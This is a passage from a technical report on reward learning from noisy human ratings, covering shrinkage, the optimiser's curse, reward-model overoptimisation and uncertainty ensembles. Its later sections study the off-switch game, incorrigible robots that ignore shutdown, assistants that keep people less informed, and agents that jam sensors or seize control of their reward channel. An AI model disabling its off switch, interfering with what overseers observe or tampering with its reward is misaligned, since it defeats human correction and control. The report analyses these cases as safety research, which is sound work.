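$$\text{posterior mean} = m + w(\bar r - m), \qquad \text{posterior variance} = (1-w)\,\tau^2, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

The learner moves its estimate a fraction $w$ of the way from the prior mean to the observed rating. The estimate is therefore closer to the prior mean than the rating is, an effect statisticians call *shrinkage*.

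For A, $w$ is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. The rating is 4 points above the prior mean, and the learner adds half of that difference to the prior mean, so the posterior mean is 7. The posterior variance is 2. For B, averaging four ratings cuts the noise variance from 4 to 1, so $w$ is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The average is 3 points above the prior mean, and the learner adds 0.8 of that difference, or 2.4 points, which gives a posterior mean of 7.4. The posterior variance is 0.8.

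A learner that takes ratings at face value picks A, which is rated 9 to B's 8. A learner that infers the true reward picks B instead, because it estimates B's reward at 7.4 and A's at 7. The advantage is modest, since B has a 59% chance of being the better outcome and choosing it would earn an average of 0.4 points more per pair.

Inference changes the choice here only because the two outcomes have different amounts of evidence. If the person had rated each once, giving A a 9 and B an 8, the posterior means would be 7 and 6.5, and both learners would pick A.

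The result also depends on the prior. If the prior variance were above 8, or the prior mean above about 6.3, the learner that infers would pick A as well. It can estimate the prior mean and variance if it has enough past sessions. Single ratings of different sessions should have a variance of 8, with 4 from real differences between sessions and 4 from noise. The learner can estimate the noise from repeated ratings of the same session. This is a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data help to set the prior.

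Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, questions where such probabilities come from in practice. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, offers an alternative that needs no prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that would still meet it under the largest error:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{minimum acceptable value}}{\text{typical size of the error}}$$

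We can take the typical error to be 2 for A's single rating and 1 for B's average of four. If the person needs a room worth at least 6, A scores (9 − 6)/2 = 1.5 and B scores (8 − 6)/1 = 2, so B wins. If the minimum is 7, the two tie, and if it is higher, A wins. With this method, the person judges how good this room has to be instead of what rooms are usually worth, and that may be easier.

### Choosing the best-looking of many

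Suppose the robot produces ten outcomes, each truly worth 5, and the person rates each of them once. The errors have a standard deviation of 2, as before. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest rating averages about 5 + 1.54 × 2, or 8.1. It would average 6.1 with two outcomes and 6.7 with three.

Each rating is unbiased, but picking the highest one leads to an overestimate because an outcome is more likely to come top if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

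The proof compares the *pick*, the option with the highest estimate, with the *best*, the option with the highest true value. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best's, and its true value is at most as high, so its overestimate is at least as large. Which option is best doesn't depend on the ratings, so the best's overestimate averages zero, and the pick's must average zero or more.

When all ten outcomes are worth the same, it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. The inflated score does harm when the learner compares it with an option whose value is well established. If the person could instead have a human cleaner whose work is reliably worth 6, a learner that treats the 8.1 as accurate will reject the cleaner in favor of a room worth 5.

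The overestimate shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. With three outcomes worth 3, 5 and 7 and one rating each, the learner picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winning score is about 1.1 points too high on average. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) fixed a simulation mistake that had led the 2006 paper to imply an overestimate of only 0.4 points for this case. The overestimate is also smaller when the options share some of their error, as when a generous mood raises every score.

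Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayes' rule and rank the options by posterior mean. Suppose the robot's outcomes vary as the prior assumes, with mean 5 and variance 4. Single ratings then have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the highest of ten is about 9.4 on average. Shrinking it halfway to the prior mean gives 7.2, which is also the chosen outcome's average true value. Each outcome has only one rating, so all ten shrink by the same proportion and the learner makes the same choice, but its estimate of that outcome's value is now right on average.

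Aouad and colleagues prove this in a general form. Let $T$ be all the feedback, $R_i$ the true reward of option $i$, and $\pi(i \mid T)$ the probability that the learner chooses option $i$ after seeing the feedback. The expected true reward of the choice $J$ is

$$E[R_J] = E\Big[\sum_i \pi(i \mid T)\, E[R_i \mid T]\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected posterior mean of whichever option the learner picks. However hard the learner searches, it gets, on average, the reward it expects. The proof doesn't require normal distributions, but the learner must compute the posterior mean $E[R_i \mid T]$ correctly, which requires the right prior and observation model.

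If the ten outcomes are all worth 5 but the learner's prior wrongly assumes that their values have a variance of 4, the learner shrinks the top score from 8.1 to 6.5, which is still 1.5 points too high. To remove the overestimate completely, its prior would have to assume that the outcomes don't differ.

### Over-optimised reward models

RLHF involves selection on a much larger scale. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how both methods affect the true reward.

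They couldn't afford enough human judgements, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers fitted smaller proxy models to most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and looked up the gold scores. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as they differ. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score for best-of-n sampling closely followed

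$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. With more training data the gold scores were higher and the over-optimisation was milder, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

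The optimiser's curse explains only part of this. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score follows the same shrinkage formula as a single rating, with $w$ equal to the variance of the gold score divided by the total variance. The expected gold score then always rises with the proxy score, but by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause, such as a different kind of noise.

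Careless raters can't be the cause in this experiment either, since the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring response as better. The proxies learned imperfectly even though the labels were consistent. A useful correction has to lower some of the proxies' scores more than others, because shrinking them all by the same fraction would leave the same response on top.

Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, this time with and without label noise. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%.

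In the noisy version, random errors flipped about a third of the labels. The trend remained, but the formula fitted less closely, explaining about 95% of the variation for the smallest proxy instead of 99%. The researchers suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Because these errors followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the experiment is a favourable test of averaging and doesn't show how well it works on people's actual mistakes.

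### When a few errors are enormous

Developers usually try to limit over-optimisation with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the error gets larger.

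For example, suppose that a reward model's score exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for large $x$, and that extreme scores are all due to error. The starting policy gets a score above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy that does so once in a hundred gains at least 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. The same gain requires less divergence if it comes from scores above a million, which the starting policy reaches once in $10^{18}$ responses. A policy that reaches them once in 100,000 responses also gains 10 points, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. With even higher scores, reached even more rarely, a policy can get any average score for almost no penalty, while nearly all its responses stay as they were and its true reward hardly changes.

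If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the best policy reaches ever higher true reward as the penalty weakens, provided that true reward has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using up to 30,000 random texts, 16,000 texts from a language model and a search for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A policy that used the best text from the search 1% of the time would have gained only 0.03 points at most, despite a divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so rarer extreme scores could still exist. The researchers also think that real errors probably depend on the true reward, and offer this as an explanation for the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

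One of their examples shows that errors can be unbiased and light-tailed and still mislead. True rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Raters make no errors on outcomes worth less than −1 or more than 1, but on the ordinary outcomes in between, their errors have mean 0 and variance 4. Nearly all the highest scores belong to ordinary outcomes, because those are the only outcomes whose scores can be raised by error. However high the learner sets its threshold, the outcomes that score above it won't be worth more than about 1 on average.

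A learner that knows how these errors work can correct for them. By Bayes' rule, an outcome with a score of 2 is worth about 0.9 on average, while one with a score of 4 is worth about 0.3. The learner should therefore prefer the outcome with the lower score.

Shrinkage corrects the optimiser's curse in this way, but the amount of shrinkage has to match the errors that people and reward models actually make. Suppose a faulty reward model gives an outcome a score of 1,000. A learner that assumes normally distributed noise, as in the A and B example, shrinks the score to about 500 and still picks that outcome. A learner that allows for occasional huge errors would mostly ignore the score.

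Limiting scores to a fixed range, as a ten-point scale does, also prevents heavy tails. But Kwa and colleagues point out that it distorts tasks in which the stakes are extreme. A stock-trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

### Approximating the posterior

The learner in the A and B example treated each outcome separately, but a real learner has to estimate the reward of many outcomes that nobody has rated. A *Gaussian process* handles this with a prior under which similar outcomes have similar rewards. Suppose nobody has rated outcome C, but it resembles A closely enough that their rewards have a covariance of 2. After A's rating of 9, the posterior mean for C is

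$$5 + \frac{2}{4 + 4}\,(9 - 5) = 6,$$

and its variance falls from 4 to 4 − 2²/8, or 3.5. The rating of A has taught the learner a little about C as well.

Daniel and colleagues used this method to teach a robot hand to pick up a cardboard box filled with metal bars. An expert rated some of the attempts from −1,000 to 1,000, and a Gaussian process predicted the ratings from the forces at the fingertips, treating the expert's errors as normally distributed noise. The learning algorithm used the posterior mean as its reward. The robot requested a rating only when the uncertainty in the predicted rating was large compared with the rating noise.

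The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials of 150 attempts each, using 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed more ratings because a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find a different grasp. A hand-written reward function based on the same forces also taught the robot to lift the box, but not to keep it upright. The robot then learned to grasp a pestle using only the ratings from the first trial. The researchers didn't run the robot with a learner that ignored rating noise, so it isn't clear how much of this success came from modelling the noise and how much from describing each grasp by a few well-chosen forces.

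For language models, the most common substitute for a posterior is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that start from different random settings or train on different samples of the data. Where their scores differ, the developer treats the reward as uncertain. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of reward, so two models can predict exactly the same preferences and still give scores that differ by a constant. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, warns that developers often forget to centre the scores, which can make the uncertainty look larger than it is.

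Many developers go beyond the posterior mean and lower the reward further where the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of doing this are cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -b \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/b}\Big)$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the scores from $K$ models, and $b$ controls the degree of pessimism. $\tilde r$ is close to the average score when $b$ is very large and close to the lowest score when $b$ is near zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, $\tilde r$ is their mean minus their variance divided by $2b$.

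This kind of pessimism differs from shrinkage. With $b$ at 1, A's value falls from 7 to 6 and B's from 7.4 to 7, so B's lead grows. But B would also beat an outcome with a posterior mean of 7.6 and a variance of 2, whose value falls to 6.6. If the posterior is right, choosing B over that outcome loses 0.2 points on average. Pessimism makes sense as insurance against a wrong posterior, or when the harm from a bad result would exceed the benefit from a good one.

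The normal approximation can also be very inaccurate. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 8 and the other two score it at 2. With $b$ at 0.5, the exact formula gives 2.8, but subtracting the variance penalty from the mean gives 0.4, which is lower than any model's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the variance itself. Hahami and colleagues present only theory, but they cite earlier experiments in which pessimistic ensembles reduced *reward hacking*, where a policy earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. In some of those experiments, taking the lowest score did worse than taking the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

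*RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two other methods. The first, dropout, repeatedly switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much its scores change. The second puts a Bayesian posterior on only the model's last layer. This method gives higher uncertainty for responses whose features differ from those in the training comparisons, much as the Gaussian process does for outcomes unlike any the person has rated.

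The researchers rewarded methods for confidence in correct predictions and penalised them for confidence in wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and models already trained to predict preferences did better than general ones. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They didn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models.

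Two other papers from 2026 did test what happens in training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the reward model outputs a calibrated range, and unreliable scores have less influence on the policy. This reduced reward hacking and improved responses on three datasets compared with methods that ignored uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines the reward model's uncertainty with the inconsistency of the human labels. It cut reward hacking by 93.6% in simple grid worlds, and the agents committed almost no safety violations with up to 30% noise in the labels. The reduction may be much smaller for a language model, because grid worlds have few states and it is easy to identify the ones a learner has little data on.

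All these methods work best when errors show up as disagreement or unfamiliarity. An ensemble can miss an error that all its members share. If every rater gives extra points for a final flourish with the vacuum cleaner, every reward model in the ensemble will learn to do the same, and their agreement will make the inflated score look reliable.

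## Asking questions, deferring, and tampering with the signal

The learner that chose between outcomes A and B used only the ratings it already had. Because it keeps a posterior for each outcome, it can also estimate how much another rating would be likely to improve its choice, and whether it would do better to let a person overrule it. But a capable learner may find ways to change the ratings it receives, and treating ratings as evidence doesn't by itself remove the incentive to do so.

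### What one more rating is worth

The learner estimated A's true reward at 7, with a variance of 2, and B's at 7.4, with a variance of 0.8, so it picks B. Suppose it can first ask the person to rate A again, with the same noise variance of 4 as before. A new rating of $x$ would move A's posterior mean to

$$7 + \frac{2}{2+4}\,(x-7).$$

This exceeds 7.4 only if $x$ is above 8.2, which has a probability of 31%. After any lower rating, the learner picks B, as it would have without asking, so the question doesn't help.

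Before asking, the learner can treat A's new posterior mean, $M$, as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 7 and variance $2^2/(2+4)$, or 0.67. The value of the question is how much better it expects to do by choosing after the answer instead of now:

$$E[\max(M,\ 7.4)] - 7.4 \approx 0.16$$

The learner should therefore ask the question if the person's time and annoyance, measured in units of reward, total less than 0.16. Another rating of B would be worth only about 0.03, because B already has four ratings and a fifth would rarely bring its estimate below 7. Even unlimited ratings of A would be worth only 0.39.

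Uncertainty is a reason to ask only when the answer could change the choice. If A's posterior mean were 3, with the same variance, another rating would almost never change the choice, so it would be worth practically nothing. An answer is worth more if the learner can reuse it. If the robot will face the same choice in 20 sessions, one more rating of A is worth about 3.3 units in total. A learner that takes the ratings at face value assigns zero value to every such question because it assumes it already knows both rewards exactly.

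The calculation also depends on the observation model. If the person's next rating had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, it would be worth only 0.05, and a learner that assumed 2 would give up as much as three times the rating's value to get it.

### Letting a person intervene

A person can also give information by stopping the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and the plan is worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

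Suppose the robot plans to throw out a stack of old magazines. Doing so is worth 2 if the magazines are rubbish and −3 if the person is keeping them, and the robot is 80% sure they are rubbish. Throwing them out at once is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, and the person stops it whenever they want the magazines, the average is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The robot therefore gains 0.6 on average by leaving its off switch alone.

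In general, the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\ 0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan worth $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always makes the right decision, $\Delta$ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot considers it possible for the plan to be good and possible for it to be bad. The reasoning is the same as for asking about A. The person's decision reveals whether $U$ is above or below zero, and free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

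The argument requires the person's decision to depend on $U$. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth half of $E[U]$, and the robot would do better to act or to switch itself off. A robot that is certain of its objective is in much the same position when the person is fallible. The off switch can only interfere with that objective, so the robot has an incentive to disable the switch.

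The incentive to wait fades as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% confidence that the magazines are rubbish, waiting for a perfectly reliable person is worth only 0.03 more than acting, so even a small delay could make acting better. If the person is fallible, waiting can be worth less than acting even without a delay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a person with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the choice between a plan worth $U$ and an off switch worth 0. With $\sigma$ at 1, the person allows the robot to throw out rubbish 88% of the time and magazines they want 5% of the time. A robot that is 80% sure still waits, because waiting is worth 1.38 and acting 1. At 99%, it acts, because waiting is worth 1.74 and acting 1.95. The robot stops waiting once it is more than about 92% sure.

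Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard some of this as correct behaviour. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of it. This argument holds when the robot's confidence is justified. But a robot that keeps learning from people will usually grow more confident, and the off switch matters most when that confidence is misplaced.

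### When the robot's model is wrong

A robot can misjudge how reliable the person is. Suppose it is 80% sure about the magazines and wrongly sets $\sigma$ at 5, so that it treats the person's decisions as only slightly better than random. It then expects a value of about 0.75 from waiting and 1 from acting, so it throws the magazines out without waiting. If the person was in fact reliable, they would have stopped the robot in the cases where it was wrong.

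The robot's idea of what could be valuable may also be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a safe action earns 1 point and a risky one earns $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action earns either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programming slip has turned the minus sign into a plus. That robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it calculates that the risky action will earn either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the person tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice. The slip coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of games, and losing 50 points in those games averages out to a loss of 2.5 points per game, which is more than the 2 points earned in the best possible outcome.

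Carey then adds an off switch that the person can use after the robot has started on the risky course. The faulty robot ignores it, for the same reason it ignores advice. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and press the switch whenever the robot starts the risky one. This earns an average of 0.9. But if another route to the risky outcome avoids the switch, the faulty robot will take it.

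Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't solve the problem either. If the reward is large, even a robot without the fault switches off, and the person gets nothing. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have expected to receive by carrying on, its behaviour depends on trivial details. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch has a tiny drawback, and avoids the switch if doing so has a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse its parts.

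These failures are consistent with the theorem about waiting, which assumes that the robot has the correct posterior. If a designer added the possibility of a sign error to the robot's prior, the robot would have a reason to listen. Carey replies that designers can't list every error that might matter, and that an off switch is meant to handle the ones they missed. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on one small verified module rather than on an entire prior. The one-in-ten failure rate is an assumption, so the example proves that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how often they would occur.

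### When the person and the robot see different things

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which a robot of this kind will shut down when it should, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed. In practice, each side usually knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make it best for a robot not to wait for the person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

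In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
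| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because the average of −1 and 5 is positive. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs old-style code immediately and waits only when it has new-style code. The person can then infer from the waiting that the code is new-style, and refuses only when it would crash the computer. This raises the average to 1.75.

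The best assistant sometimes defers less to a better-informed person. Garber and colleagues give an example with three equally likely software versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code. The first type is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three versions, and the second is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits for the person to decide whether to run the code, and the average result is worth 1. If the person can see the whole number, the best assistant runs the first type without asking and waits only with the second. The average rises to 1.33, but the person has a say in only half of the cases.

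Letting the assistant send a short message before it acts can also reduce deference. But if it can tell the person everything it has observed, there is always a best policy in which it waits every time. Garber and colleagues don't know how often cases like their counterexamples arise in practice. They also assume that waiting carries no penalty. Earlier work showed that the main results of the original game require this assumption.

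The assistant defers less only when that gives the person a better result, but Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs in the model may not express everything the person wants. An assistant that avoids shutdown to increase those payoffs could then do harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lets the right response to a shutdown request depend on the circumstances, and it drops the common requirement that an agent must never cause such a request. For example, an agent whose plan would end in catastrophe perhaps ought to prompt a shutdown request.

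More troubling, the assistant may control what the person sees. Garber and colleagues show that if the person ignores what they could learn from the assistant's waiting, giving that person more information can lower the payoff. An assistant might then do better by keeping them less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that interfere with a person's observations. In one of its models, people take what they observe at face value, so someone who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer acts as though it is 37 degrees. Someone who scores a room this way will give a high score to one that only looks tidy.

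### Manufacturing evidence

An agent can also tamper with the score after the person gives it. Everitt and Hutter model such tampering as the only source of error. In their model, the agent takes action $a$ and receives the number $r$, and the resulting state $s$ includes the condition of the agent's sensor.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The distribution $B$ covers what will happen, with $B(s \mid a)$ as the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$ and $B(r \mid s)$ as the probability of then receiving reward $r$. The distribution $C$ covers possible utility functions $u$. It starts as a prior, $C(u)$, and the agent updates it on the assumption that the reward it received is accurate. The value of an action is the utility that the agent expects to attribute to the result after this update:

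$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,\hat u(s,r), \qquad \text{where } \hat u(s,r) = \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

Here $\hat u(s,r)$ is the average utility of the state under the updated beliefs. After the agent receives reward $r$ in state $s$, the only utility functions left are those with $u(s) = r$. They all give the state the value $r$, so their average is also $r$:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r r\,B(r \mid s)$$

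This is the expected reward, which is why the agent values tampering just as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

Everitt and Hutter's numerical example is about chess, but it also applies to the robot in the living room. Suppose the robot assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that toys under the sofa bother the person, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that the person likes having them there. Pushing the toys under the sofa is worth −1 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second, and leaving them alone is worth 0 on both. The robot can also jam its receiver so that every score reads 1.

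If the robot pushes the toys under the sofa and jams the receiver, it will certainly read a 1. Only the second hypothesis fits a score of 1 for this room, so the robot will become certain that the person likes the toys there. The plan therefore has a value of 1, the highest possible. The robot will have manufactured evidence for the preference that is easier to satisfy, although it initially thought that preference was less likely.

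### The consistency rule

Everitt and Hutter add a rule that restricts the agent to *consistency-preserving* actions. For every state $s$ that an allowed action might lead to, and for every reward $r$, it must be true that

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s), \qquad \text{where } C(r \mid s) = \sum_u C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u).$$

The left side is the probability of receiving the reward. The right side is the probability that the state is worth that much, according to the agent's prior over utility functions. With the receiver jammed, the robot predicts a score of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the person give only a 1/3 chance that the room is worth 1, so the rule forbids the plan. The rule allows pushing the toys under the sofa with a working receiver, because both sides then give a 2/3 chance of −1 and a 1/3 chance of 1.

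For any allowed action, the agent's expected posterior equals its prior:

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)$$

The robot can still learn from whatever score arrives, but it can't choose an action because of the direction in which the score will move its beliefs. The value of an allowed action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

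which no longer contains the received reward. Pushing the toys under the sofa is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the robot leaves them alone.

Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a small simulation whose 20 states combined five situations with four sensor conditions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor gave the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose only among consistency-preserving actions, and under most settings these all left the sensor intact.

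The rule's main attraction is that the designer doesn't have to list the ways an agent could tamper. But $B$ and $C$ must agree exactly in every state where the sensor is intact. To achieve this, Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states that are certainly free of tampering and solving for the prior that matches the predicted rewards there. Two well-chosen states were enough in their simulation, which had only ten possible utility functions. They leave open what happens when the match is only approximate. The proof also covers just one action followed by one reward, and requires at least one allowed action.

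The rule removes the incentive to tamper, but it still allows some tampering. If the robot's two hypotheses about the toys were equally likely, a receiver that reversed every score would satisfy the rule, because 1 and −1 would still have equal probabilities. The robot would gain nothing by reversing the scores and would learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter reply that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, so an agent with no incentive to tamper is unlikely to do it by accident.

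Allowing for human error in the scores doesn't remove the robot's incentive to tamper with them. With the earlier prior (mean 5, variance 4) and a noise variance of 4, a receiver jammed at 10 would produce a posterior mean of 7.5, while an untampered score for a typical room leaves it at 5 on average. Shrinkage halves the robot's gain from jamming the receiver, from 5 to 2.5.

This seems to conflict with Russell's claim that a robot that hijacks its reward signal only loses information, but the two positions assume different observation models. Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent predicts that a jammed receiver will read 1, then interprets the 1 as if the receiver were working. A robot that took the jamming into account would predict a reading of 1 whatever the person wanted, so its beliefs would stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and the plan would be worth −1/3. Everitt and Hutter agree that an agent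 with a correct model of its sensor would probably avoid the problem. They doubt that designers can specify such a model for every way a capable agent might interfere, particularly if its world model is inside a neural network that they can't read.

### What the reward refers to

Everitt and Hutter's guarantee also requires utility functions that depend on the world and not on the sensor. They point out that a function that values the reward number itself will always fit the rewards an agent has seen, whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor. They propose excluding such functions or giving them a low prior probability.

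*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) builds a broader argument on this ambiguity. When people give an agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, the agent has to work out what that something is. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

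In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can form a *distal* hypothesis, that reward is the number on the box, and a *proximal* one, that reward is the number the camera sees. Both fit the past data equally well. To test them, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, which would refute the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent's best policy would be to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

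The box is always right, so a better rating procedure wouldn't help. Staging some examples of tampering in training and pressing a button to mark them as not counting wouldn't obviously help either. The proximal hypothesis would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which again fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen grants that enough complications of this kind might make the proximal hypothesis too unlikely for the agent to consider.

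The full argument depends on several assumptions, and Cohen says where they fail. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, and must plan rationally under uncertainty. It must also find the two hypotheses comparably plausible, which a chess program would not, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about computers on planet Earth. The agent must give up little reward by testing, compared with the rewards at stake, which isn't true of a *myopic* agent that cares only about its next few rewards. Finally, gaining control of its reward must be possible, and the agent must be able to outmanoeuvre the people who would try to stop it.

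Another response is Turner's view that reward reinforces computations and is not what a trained system aims at. Cohen answers that an agent that has to work out its task as it goes, like someone playing an unfamiliar video game, must treat some observation as information about its goal, and the agent can interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. Cohen also expects better training methods to favour policies that pursue reward more effectively. That prediction doesn't show that any given network reasons this way, and Turner's objection still applies to systems that do a narrow task well without reasoning about where their reward comes from.

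The evidential model from the start of this report, $r = \theta + \varepsilon$, is a partial answer. A designer who uses it has already decided that the goal is $\theta$ and not $r$, so the proximal hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, which no experiment can raise. The difficulty is then to define $\theta$ within the agent's world model, as something like "how much the person values the room". If the agent has to learn what $\theta$ refers to from the scores alone, the ambiguity returns. Cohen argues that inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, because a person's recorded actions are consistent both with wanting good results in the world and with wanting those actions to appear in the recording.

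Cohen and colleagues discuss other remedies, including myopia, imitating people instead of maximising anything, and risk aversion. Cohen has designed a risk-averse agent that judges each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible models of the world. When every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place. Some plausible model will predict disaster for almost any radically new plan, so the agent should avoid taking over its reward channel. It asks for help to avoid the worst case, whereas the learner choosing between A and B asks only when the answer is likely to improve its choice on average.

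### Learning without steering

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out conditions for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on what it has learned so far. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who has adopted the banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has adopted the doctor's.

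A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience merely reveals those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is the agent's complete history of actions and observations, and $\mu$ is a possible environment.

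If the child's parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fixed fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the child can't change the odds, but it is still influenceable because asking the father instead of the mother can change the answer.

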